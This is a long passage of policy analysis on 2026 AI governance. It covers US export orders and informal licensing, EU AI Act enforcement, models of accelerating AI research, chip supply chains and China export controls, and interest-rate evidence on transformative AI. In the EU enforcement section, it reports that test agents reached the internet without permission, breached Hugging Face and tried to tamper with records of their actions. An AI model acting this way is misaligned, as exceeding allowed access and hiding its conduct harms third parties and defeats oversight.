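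At the end of June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna) only to a small group of trusted partners. The government had reportedly requested this restriction, though it issued no export order. In August, the administration had a framework for handling new models but did not publish it.

Critics call the result de facto licensing, meaning that companies need government approval in practice though no law requires it. The GPT-5.6 release is good evidence for the charge. OpenAI had just seen a competitor become unable to offer two of its models to any customer, so it had an obvious reason to treat a government request as an instruction. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons, as Anthropic did in April when it limited the first version of Mythos to selected partners because of what the model could do, two months before any export order.

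Because the framework is unpublished, the charge is harder to assess and the system is harder to challenge. When a legislature creates a licensing system, it normally says who must apply, what they must show and how long officials may take. A refused applicant can go to court and argue that officials broke those rules. A company that holds back a model after a phone call has no decision to appeal, and a smaller company may not know whom to call. The encryption rules that Daniel Bernstein challenged in court were at least published.

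An informal approach has some advantages. Officials can adjust a request as they learn more about a model, whereas a law passed in June might have required a test that was out of date by autumn. Officials can also use secret information about threats that the government could not put in a published rule. These advantages depend on officials being competent and even-handed, and companies that had followed the February dispute had reason to doubt that officials were even-handed.

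On 29 September the administration moved to a voluntary accord, which Basu's headline called Trump's AI "constitution". Companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it. But Executive Order 14409 was also voluntary, and ten days after Trump signed it, Anthropic received a compulsory order. Companies deciding whether to cooperate will consider what happened in June as well as what they have signed.

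Proposals for the government to take shares in AI companies also appeared in June and July. In August 2025 it had agreed to take about 10% of the chip maker Intel, without a seat on the board. A stake in an AI company would give taxpayers part of the profits, but it might carry no general vote, like Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic. The government also showed in June that it can stop a model without owning any shares. Owning shares might even make it less willing to do so, because a delay would reduce the value of its investment.

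### What an observer could have foreseen in January 2026

By mid-January, a careful observer could have predicted a fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's contracts contained limits that were incompatible with Hegseth's instruction of 9 January, and Amodei published an essay that month calling for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The observer could also have predicted that the government might use the Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration had used in 2023 to make AI companies report on their largest training runs. Hegseth threatened to use the act but then chose a different measure.

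The role of the supply chain laws would have been much harder to predict. Both laws were public, but officials had never used them against an American company, and their history suggested they were aimed at foreign spies and saboteurs. The court rulings were no easier to predict. Four judges ruled on whether the designations were lawful; two sided with the government and two with Anthropic.

In January 2026, most evidence suggested that the government would not control model releases. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind a Biden-era rule restricting exports of the most advanced models. In December, Trump signed an order to curb the states' power to regulate AI. Someone who took these actions as signs of the administration's beliefs would have expected it to leave release decisions to the companies. The June executive order would have seemed to confirm this until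 the letter arrived ten days later.

A better method would have been to ask which officials could quickly stop a model that frightened them. Commerce Department officials would have been near the top of that list, because the department can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, as it did in 2022 with Nvidia's AI chips for China. This method shows who holds a power but not what would lead them to use it, which in this case was another company's report about a jailbreak.

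Predicting what "the government" would do would also have been a mistake, because its agencies and officials acted inconsistently with one another. The Pentagon was removing Claude while the National Security Agency was using Mythos, and Michael was still negotiating after Hegseth had declared his decision final. Some published scenarios in which the state took control of a leading AI company were closer to these events than a forecast of continued deregulation, but the state in those scenarios was generally more coordinated.

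The institutions acted at very different speeds. The president's directive took effect within hours, and the export order shut down two models in an evening. Lin took 17 days after Anthropic sued to issue an injunction and more than five months to reach a final ruling. Congress was still considering a bill in late July. If AI progress were much faster, emergency rulings would often settle a dispute, because the facts would change before a court could finish the case. This had already begun to happen in the Pentagon dispute. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, its judges declined to say whether it was lawful. By the time they ruled that it was lawful, the Pentagon had almost finished replacing Claude.

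## The EU AI Act and how fast laws can be made

The American measures of 2026 could take effect quickly because Congress had passed the laws they relied on years earlier. The European Union wrote a new law for AI instead. The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, put forward the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on frontier models in August 2026, more than five years later.

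### A law about uses, rewritten to cover models

After the Commission proposes a law, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each adopt a position, then negotiate a common text. The Council of the EU's *Timeline artificial intelligence* dates the AI Act proposal to 21 April 2021 and the Council's position to 6 December 2022.

The 2021 draft regulated AI by what people used it for. Software that screened job applicants or decided welfare claims was high-risk, and its makers had to meet standards for data quality and prove that they had. Chatbots faced only light transparency rules. The Berkman Klein Center's *EU AI Act* (2023) points out that the draft had nothing on general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything, such as the one behind ChatGPT.

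OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while Parliament was still working on its position. In June 2023 Parliament proposed a separate set of rules for the kind of model behind ChatGPT, and negotiators agreed on a final version that December. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* disputes the common view that the chatbot surprised lawmakers and wrecked their plan. It argues that member states had already agreed to impose some duties on general-purpose systems. The Council adopted its position only six days after ChatGPT came out, which supports this argument. But Parliament's more demanding rules came later, and ChatGPT made them politically urgent.

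The slow procedure helped in this case. If the EU had passed the Commission's draft within 18 months, it would have had an AI law with no rules for the models that frontier companies build.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The rules for high-risk AI were due in August 2026, but on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them (Council of the EU, *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

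The EU now enforces the rules it added late, while the high-risk rules at the centre of the original draft do not yet apply. Someone who read that draft in 2021 would have expected the first cases to concern hiring software rather than OpenAI.

### What the Commission can do to a frontier AI company

Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Because the most advanced models could cause large-scale harm, their makers must also tell the Commission when they are developing one, test it, reduce dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it and Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*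 (Soares, 2026).

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three escalating powers of the Commission's AI Office. It can demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model and ask for access to it, including its source code. Finally, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can request that a company reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale, or withdraw the model. If the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding.

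A company that refuses any of these requests risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, 3% would be over €9 billion. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission must show the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply before it can impose the fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel it.

On paper this goes further than anything Congress has given an American agency specifically for AI. But the Commission can withdraw a model only from the European market, so it could not use this power to stop a company from training a model in California or using the model there for research. The threat of withdrawal is also weaker when Europeans want the model, as they did with Mythos.

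The AI Office is small. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. The Commission describes informal compliance talks with companies as its "first tool of choice".

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By then it also had a serious incident to deal with.

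In July OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work separately on hacking exercises. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission, took private information from Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. According to a Chinese news report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post.

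The European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in October. It later asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In early December, formal investigations seemed likely to open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

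The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' models escaped during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking argue that the companies may still have failed in their duty to assess risks. If the exemption covers internal testing, much of the Act would not apply where an intelligence explosion would probably begin.

Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened its first case within months of gaining its powers, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. At the same pace, the Commission would issue no fine for the July breach before the end of 2027. American pressure could slow enforcement further. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened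 retaliation.

### American states and Congress

American states passed their AI laws faster than the EU but required less of developers. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December, each in the year it was introduced. Both laws require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California had a head start because its legislature had already debated a stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The fines are also much smaller than the EU's, with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California. Chan and colleagues cite both laws among the reporting rules they consider inadequate for tracking how companies automate their own research.

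The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, however, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. Trump's executive order of December 2025 could not repeal state laws, which only Congress or the courts can override.

Congress has found it easier to block AI proposals than to pass them. After the Hugging Face breach, lawmakers proposed requiring developers to be able to shut down a model that posed a severe risk. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors who reintroduce their bills may have more success in the next Congress, since Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres.

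### How much faster AI progress could become

Whether five years is too long for a law depends on how much AI changes in that time. Chan and colleagues examine how automated research could speed up AI progress through better software alone. Companies would use AI systems to find ways to make AI cheaper to run or more capable. The same computers could then do more research, which would improve the systems again. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one frontier company could run the equivalent of at least several million of them, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

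New ideas usually become harder to find as a field advances, so a growing workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress. Chan and colleagues compare these two effects using *r*, the returns to research effort. In their model, λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra research labour, β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, and *r* = λ/β. If AI does all the research, research labour grows in proportion to software quality, *A*, and the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A* raised to the power λ − β.

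- If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before.
- If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.
- If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer and the acceleration fades.

Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates Chan and colleagues use, studied three areas of AI research and found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages across the three areas are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the last, because (1/2)^0.39 ≈ 0.76. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months, so the next doublings would take about 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as now, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

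The calculation starts when AI has taken over all AI research, which hasn't happened, and it leaves out several obstacles. Chan and colleagues discuss four frictions:

- **Diminishing returns** are already part of *r*, but the estimates are uncertain. The 90% ranges for the three areas run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of them include values at which progress would slow down.
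- **Computing power and data** may run short. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not cause an explosion. The supply of internet text is also growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, though models can now learn from their own attempts in areas such as coding.
- **Tasks that are hard to automate** could hold up everything else, and nobody has good data on which tasks those would be.
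- **Slow processes** limit how often a company can produce a new model. A training run can take three months or more.

The estimates of *r* may also be too high. They come from years when companies were rapidly adding computing power, so some of the progress credited to better ideas may have been due to bigger computers. The estimates may instead be too low, for example because they leave out improvements made after a model's main training. The tenfold figure is therefore best treated as a plausible case to plan for.

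### Response times at today's pace and at ten times that pace

The table compares how long several decisions took. It measures progress in years, where one year of progress is the amount AI now improves in 12 months. The last column shows how many times faster than now AI would have to improve to make one year of progress before the decision took effect.

| Decision | Days | Years of progress at today's pace | Years of progress at ten times the pace | Speed-up at which a full year's worth passes |
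|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from letter to shutdown | 1 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 365 times |
| Injunction protecting Anthropic, from the February posts | 27 | 0.07 | 0.7 | 14 times |
| Judge Lin's main ruling, from the same posts | 181 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 times |
| Law postponing parts of the AI Act, from proposal to force | 250 | 0.7 | 7 | 1.5 times |
| AI Act, from proposal to force | 1,198 | 3.3 | 33 | Already passed |
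| AI Act, from proposal to enforcement on frontier models | 1,929 | 5.3 | 53 | Already passed |

A limit of one year's worth of progress at today's pace is arbitrary, but a lot can change in that time, as it did in Anthropic's own research during 2026. By this standard, writing a major new law is already too slow. Amending one becomes too slow when progress is 1.5 times as fast as today, and reaching a full court judgment becomes too slow when it is twice as fast. At ten times today's pace, an injunction would barely stay within the limit. The Commission took roughly three months to ask its first questions about the Hugging Face breach, and at ten times today's pace that delay would equal about two and a half years' worth of progress.

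An official's order is fast enough in every case, and a decision by a company's chief executive or board would be too. People can also make these decisions without hearing the other side. So very fast progress would favour the officials who issue orders over the judges and legislators who normally check them.

The figures for the AI Act at ten times the pace mean that the law would arrive after the main events were over. They are not forecasts, since AI could not improve at that rate for five years without reaching physical limits. If we measure from the start of the acceleration, institutions fall behind more gradually. The first doubling would still take 4.5 months, so courts would keep up fairly well for the first half-year. But the doubling times in Chan and colleagues' model add up to only about 19 months, at which point the model predicts infinite progress and no longer makes sense.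 A legislature that began work on the first day and moved as fast as the EU did would finish 20 months later.

The starting points in the table are not strictly comparable. The export order's single day leaves out the time officials spent assessing the warning and asking Anthropic to pause, and the laws' totals leave out the preparation before the Commission made its proposals. Including that time would make all the totals longer but probably wouldn't change the order of the rows.

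### Ways in which slow institutions could still matter

Even when a legislature is too slow to respond to events, the executive can use laws it passed earlier, as happened with the export order and the Pentagon's designations. In a fast transition, the AI Act's five-year history would therefore matter less than how quickly the Commission could use it. But old laws can fit new problems badly, as the American supply chain laws did, and the AI Act's research exemption may protect the activity that now worries the Commission.

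Governments could also make some decisions in advance. Chan and colleagues suggest preparing measures that officials can activate as evidence comes in, such as limits on how much a company's AI may improve within a set period, or arrangements with data centres to pause particular research. If the condition for activating a measure were also set in advance, the response would take only as long as someone needs to notice that the condition has been met. In Europe, the Commission might be able to write such a condition into a company's binding commitments.

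This approach depends on good measurements, which the companies would mostly have to supply. Uuk summarises an open letter criticising the Act because its most demanding duties already rely on companies' own declarations. The approach also requires lawmakers to choose the right condition years ahead, and the Commission's 2021 draft left out general-purpose models entirely. Chan and colleagues add that a government could abuse a badly designed mechanism to slow down every company except its favourite.

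AI could make institutions faster. A court could use it to go through evidence, and a ministry could use it to compare drafts or answer thousands of public comments overnight. It would do less to shorten the steps that exist to give people time, such as a company's right to reply before the Commission fines it, or bargaining among 27 governments. Officials who used AI companies' models to regulate those same companies would also depend even more on the companies for information.

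Finally, progress may not accelerate this much. Some researchers expect AI to spread slowly through the economy whatever happens in the laboratories, which would give governments more time to deal with its effects. Chan and colleagues accept that scientific experiments and supply chains could delay the consequences of even superhuman AI. If *r* were 0.73, the bottom of one of the estimated ranges, and β stayed at its average, each doubling of software quality would take about 21% longer than the last. That would leave enough time for court rulings and amendments to existing laws. A new law on the AI Act's schedule would still arrive more than three years after it was proposed, so legislators would have to write it for models that did not yet exist.

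## Chips, data centres and investors

Frontier AI depends on money from investors and on equipment that only a few companies can make. A supplier can restrain an AI company by not delivering equipment, and investors can do so by declining to put in more money, while a legislature may need years.

### Who makes the hardware

Nvidia, an American company, designs more AI chips than anyone else but has other companies make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, prints Nvidia's designs onto silicon using lithography machines, which project circuit patterns with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells EUV machines. Each AI chip also needs very fast memory, which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The finished chips go into data centres, the largest of which use as much electricity as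 a city.

TSMC had a record 72.5% of the market for contract chip manufacturing in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts Samsung at 5.9% and China's SMIC at 5.4%. These figures include chips for phones and cars, so they understate TSMC's lead in AI chips.

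Nobody has had to replace one of these suppliers in an emergency, so the table uses past projects as a rough guide to how long it would take.

| Stage | Main suppliers | How long a replacement might take |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, with Google, Amazon and AMD as rivals | Rival chips exist, but engineers would have to adapt their software |
| Manufacture | TSMC | About four and a half years: TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and reached volume production in late 2024 |
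| Lithography | ASML | More than a decade: ASML shipped prototype EUV machines in 2006, and mass production with them began in 2019 |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Two years or more for a new factory |
| Data centres | Cloud companies and some AI companies | Months to years: xAI fitted out an existing building in Memphis in 122 days in 2024 |
| Power | Utilities and makers of generators | Often several years for a large grid connection, less with generators on site |

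Nvidia is easier to replace than its size suggests. The research group Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of chips it designs itself. But Google, like Nvidia, Amazon and AMD, relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make its chips. A war or blockade around Taiwan, which China claims, could therefore stop most of the world's supply of new AI chips even if nobody intended to stop AI.

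ASML would be the hardest supplier to replace, but if it stopped supplying machines, the effect would be slow, because TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it has, at least until those machines needed parts or repairs. If TSMC stopped production, every existing chip would still run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, which are Nvidia chips from 2022. If an intelligence explosion came from better software on existing computers, cutting off new chips might do little to stop it. Cutting them off would do more if AI research turned out to need ever larger experiments.

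The owner of a data centre can switch off a model at once, but the AI company may be able to move to another data centre. If the company lost its only source of chips, it would have no replacement, but the loss would take longer to have an effect. The suppliers that are hardest to replace are therefore more useful for shaping the years before a crisis than for handling one.

### Selling chips to China

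The United States has used this supply chain against China since October 2022. The Commerce Department began requiring companies to get a licence to sell China chips above a certain level of performance, and it normally refused. The rule also applied to factories in Taiwan, because the department claims authority over chips that foreigners make with American tools or software, which every advanced chip factory uses.

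Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip that stayed just within the limits. Officials tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20 too. It reversed the decision in July, and in August it agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue.

A larger reversal followed in 2025, when Trump said after meeting Xi Jinping that he would allow sales of the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20 though not Nvidia's best chip. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider H200 applications case by case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says the decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The arrangement included a 25% tariff on the chips, which had to pass through the United States on their way from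 Taiwan to China.

By 11 May the department had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. The companies had asked for more than 3.4 million, according to a congressional report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the approved chips equalled roughly 4% of the world's AI computing power at the time. The buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which the Pentagon says have ties to the Chinese military.

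Few of these chips arrived. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible. Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, and several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. But Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, withheld approval for large-scale imports, and about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

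### Who decided, and what difference it made

On the American side, the decisions belonged to the president and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues the licences. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Stanciuc's (2026) summary of the report, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, notes that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. Officials elsewhere in the government could not stop him.

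Once the US government approved H200 sales to China, however, the Chinese government's decision mattered more. Each sale needed approval from both governments, so either could block it. Anyone who had followed only the American rules in January would have expected hundreds of thousands of H200s to be running in China by the autumn.

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries and use them over the internet, which the existing rules on shipping chips did not cover. One provider was Megaspeed, a Singapore company with chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. American officials are investigating whether it also diverted chips to China. Huang resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

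On 16 November the Commerce Department acted against this kind of renting with a rule that took effect the same day. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that foreign data centres serving companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face extra licensing requirements. A member of Congress had introduced a bill with a similar aim in 2025, but only the House had passed it.

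The department needed no new law, so it could have acted earlier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was frustrated by its delay in restricting exports to Megaspeed. Four days after the new rule, he said no further limits on older Nvidia chips were needed. At the time, senators were proposing to let Congress review licences for advanced chips.

It is harder to say how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which impressed many researchers in late 2024, on about 2,000 H800s, the chips Nvidia had designed to fit the first set of limits. This is evidence that those limits were not very effective. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier that year that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

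The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Chinese suppliers. SMIC's revenue rose 20% in one quarter in 2026, though much of that came from ordinary chips and some growth would have happened without the controls. The restriction on lithography has been harder to get around. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has not let ASML ship EUV machines to China since 2019, so SMIC has to make its best chips with older machines, which is slower and more expensive.

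### Cloud companies

Frontier AI companies rent much of their computing power. Epoch AI estimates from chip sales, company accounts and analysts' figures that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and the other frontier developers together used less than half of the total.

A cloud company can put pressure on an AI company by raising prices, giving another customer priority or declining to build the next data centre. In an extreme case, it could cut off access and face a lawsuit. Some cloud companies also own shares in the AI companies they supply and compete with them. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic and trains the rival Gemini models.

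Still, one cloud company's refusal might not change much. Anthropic buys from both Amazon and Google, and a company that Microsoft turned away could try Oracle. Moving a large training run takes time, though, and switching would be harder during a shortage, when other providers would have little spare capacity. If all five refused together, they could stop almost any AI company that lacked its own data centres, but competition law makes such an agreement risky without a government's backing.

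A government could use the same concentration to enforce a pause in training, by giving orders to five cloud companies that already measure how much computing power each customer uses. The government would then depend on those companies to make its decision effective. They may become less important if AI companies build more of their own data centres, as xAI has done.

### Investors and a fall in the market

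Building AI computing capacity costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. In November 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. OpenAI's revenue was then running at about $20 billion a year. The commitments that Anthropic has to meet within a year are smaller.

A company in this position has to grow very quickly or keep raising money. Anthropic has sold shares to the public, while OpenAI has postponed its own offering. Anthropic's founders can outvote the new shareholders, whose influence comes mainly from the price they will pay for further shares. If investors refuse the next round of funding, the company still keeps the computers that earlier rounds paid for.

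Investors may soon have more to decide. Epoch AI expects that OpenAI and Anthropic could grow quickly for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing power. After that, the companies could keep scaling up only if the economy changed enough to pay for it. To fund that growth, investors would have to believe in something close to transformative AI before it arrived.

A sharp fall in the market would most hurt companies that depend on new investment. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta make large profits from other businesses, so they could set terms for struggling AI companies or buy them, although their own spending on AI has grown so much that they would have to cut back too. Anthropic's founders would keep their votes but might have to choose between accepting such terms and running out of computing power.

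Governments would also gain influence. A government that considered AI vital to national security could buy shares, guarantee loans or sign large contracts, and attach conditions. In 2025 the US government took a stake in Intel while the company was struggling. The Chinese government could keep funding Chinese AI for political reasons while private investors pulled out of the American industry.

If the fall came before AI could do most AI research, it would probably slow progress and give legislators and courts more time. If it came later, the leading company could keep improving its software on the computers it already had. A crash would also leave the chips behind, as the telecoms crash of the early 2000s left fibre-optic cable that later internet companies used cheaply.

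### What interest rates should say about growth

Investors also make forecasts, because they lose money if they misjudge the future. Economists have looked for investors' views on transformative AI in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that these rates should rise if people expect either explosive growth or human extinction.

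Suppose someone gives up a dollar of spending now and lends it for a year. She will want interest for two reasons. She is impatient, and she might not live to spend the money, so she discounts the future at a rate ρ. She also expects to be richer next year, when an extra dollar will be worth less to her. If her consumption grows at rate *g*, the value of an extra dollar falls at about *g*/σ, where σ measures how willing she is to move spending from one year to another. She is content to lend a little more or a little less when the interest rate exactly makes up for both effects:

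*r* = ρ + *g*/σ

If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year implies a real interest rate of 2%. If AI raises growth to 30%, the rate rises to 31%, because people who expect to be much richer have little reason to save and will lend only at a high rate. With σ = 2, the rate would be 16%, still far above anything in recent history. The risk of extinction raises ρ, so a 5% chance each year that nobody will be alive to be repaid adds about five percentage points to the rate.

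In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), the same three economists compared this theory with actual rates. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect public information. The US 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. The table shows how much their model adds to that rate for different beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive.

| Chance of transformative AI | Added to the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
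|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

Real rates had never been above 5% in their data, so they concluded that investors thought transformative AI within ten years was very unlikely. They also gave reasons to take investors seriously. After American hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, for instance, lithium producers' share prices rose 461%, although the government had not revealed that the bombs used lithium.

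The argument is strongest against confident predictions of very early arrival. Assuming investors see no chance of transformative AI, the model predicts a rate of 2.8%, 1.2 points above the actual figure. That error is about as large as the effect of a 20% chance by 2043, so we cannot infer from low rates whether investors thought the chance was 20% or zero.

### Reasons rates might stay low anyway

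One objection is that few traders can afford the bets that would correct the market. Someone who expects rates to rise can bet against long-term bonds, but if rates first fall by one percentage point, a bet against bonds with a duration of 20 years loses about 20%. A fund manager whose clients leave after two bad years cannot wait ten years for the profit. The profit may also be worth little if AI has made everyone rich or killed everyone. Chow and colleagues accept these limits, but they estimate the opportunity in US government bonds alone at $1 trillion and doubt that traders would ignore it.

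Risk can also push rates down, because people who think AI might make them much richer or much poorer may save more in case it goes badly. In the standard model, this subtracts Var/(2σ²) from the rate, where Var is the variance of growth. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, if expected growth rises to 5% with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the variance term subtracts eight points and the real rate is −2%.

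Inequality could have a similar effect if the gains go to people who own AI companies while most workers fear for their wages and save more. Chow and colleagues think this would only reduce the rise in interest rates, because rich people's choices have more influence on asset markets and growth of 30% would have to benefit most of the economy. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, disagrees. In his model, reported in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero.

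The 30-year real interest rate has risen by nearly one percentage point since the original argument, to about 2.5% at the end of 2025. In the model, a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would raise the rate by a similar amount, but government borrowing and tighter monetary policy could explain the increase equally well. In March 2026, Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth were still not showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

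### Bond yields when new models come out

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI, so Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how they changed around major AI model releases. They used 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model, and measured yields on US government bonds, including inflation-protected bonds, for up to 30 trading days before and after each release.

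Long-term yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, chance would produce a change this large 3.9% of the time in a window of 15 trading days on either side, and 13.2% of the time in the 30-day window. The 30-day result is too high to rule out luck.

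They then used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to separate good news about AI progress from bad. Forecasters moved their median date for general AI closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of 13 others. Yields fell mainly around the first 17, where the corrected chance of a fluke was 0.7% for the shorter window and 4.0% for the longer one. Yields did not rise significantly around the other 13. The broad stock market and Nvidia's share price mostly behaved as they did around random dates.

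Investors seem to respond to AI progress, but in the opposite direction to what the simple theory predicts for faster growth. A standard model implies that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the first figure would add up to a loss of 1.5 points of annual growth, which is hard to believe unless other news was pushing expectations up. Andrews and Farboodi mention inequality, greater demand for safe assets and improved government finances as other explanations, but say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

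People have drawn opposite conclusions from this research. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) reported an earlier version, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, and concluded that markets do not. Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors do take the possibility seriously, because otherwise a new chatbot would not be expected to affect the price of a 20-year government bond.

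Interest rates are weak evidence of which institutions would be in charge, but a follow-up study by the economist Björkegren, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), comes closer to that question. It compares open models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which a company keeps on its own computers. Yields fell after releases of closed models and rose after releases of open ones. Investors may expect a few companies to keep the gains from closed models and the wider economy to share the gains from open ones, which would fit the explanation based on inequality. The open models came largely from different companies than the closed ones, including Meta and China's DeepSeek, so investors could also have been reacting to who released them.

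## China's government and international agreements on AI

In 2026 the Chinese government blocked most of the H200 chips that the US government had licensed for sale to China from entering the country. Any worldwide limit on AI would need both governments to agree. Since 2023 governments have sought agreement on AI at summits, at the United Nations and in private talks, but nothing they have agreed legally requires a frontier AI company to change what it does.

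### Who decides in China

Xi Jinping, the leader of China and its Communist Party, chairs the party's commission on cyberspace. The commission's staff office is also the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the government's internet regulator and the main regulator of chatbots. The CAC therefore reports almost directly to Xi.

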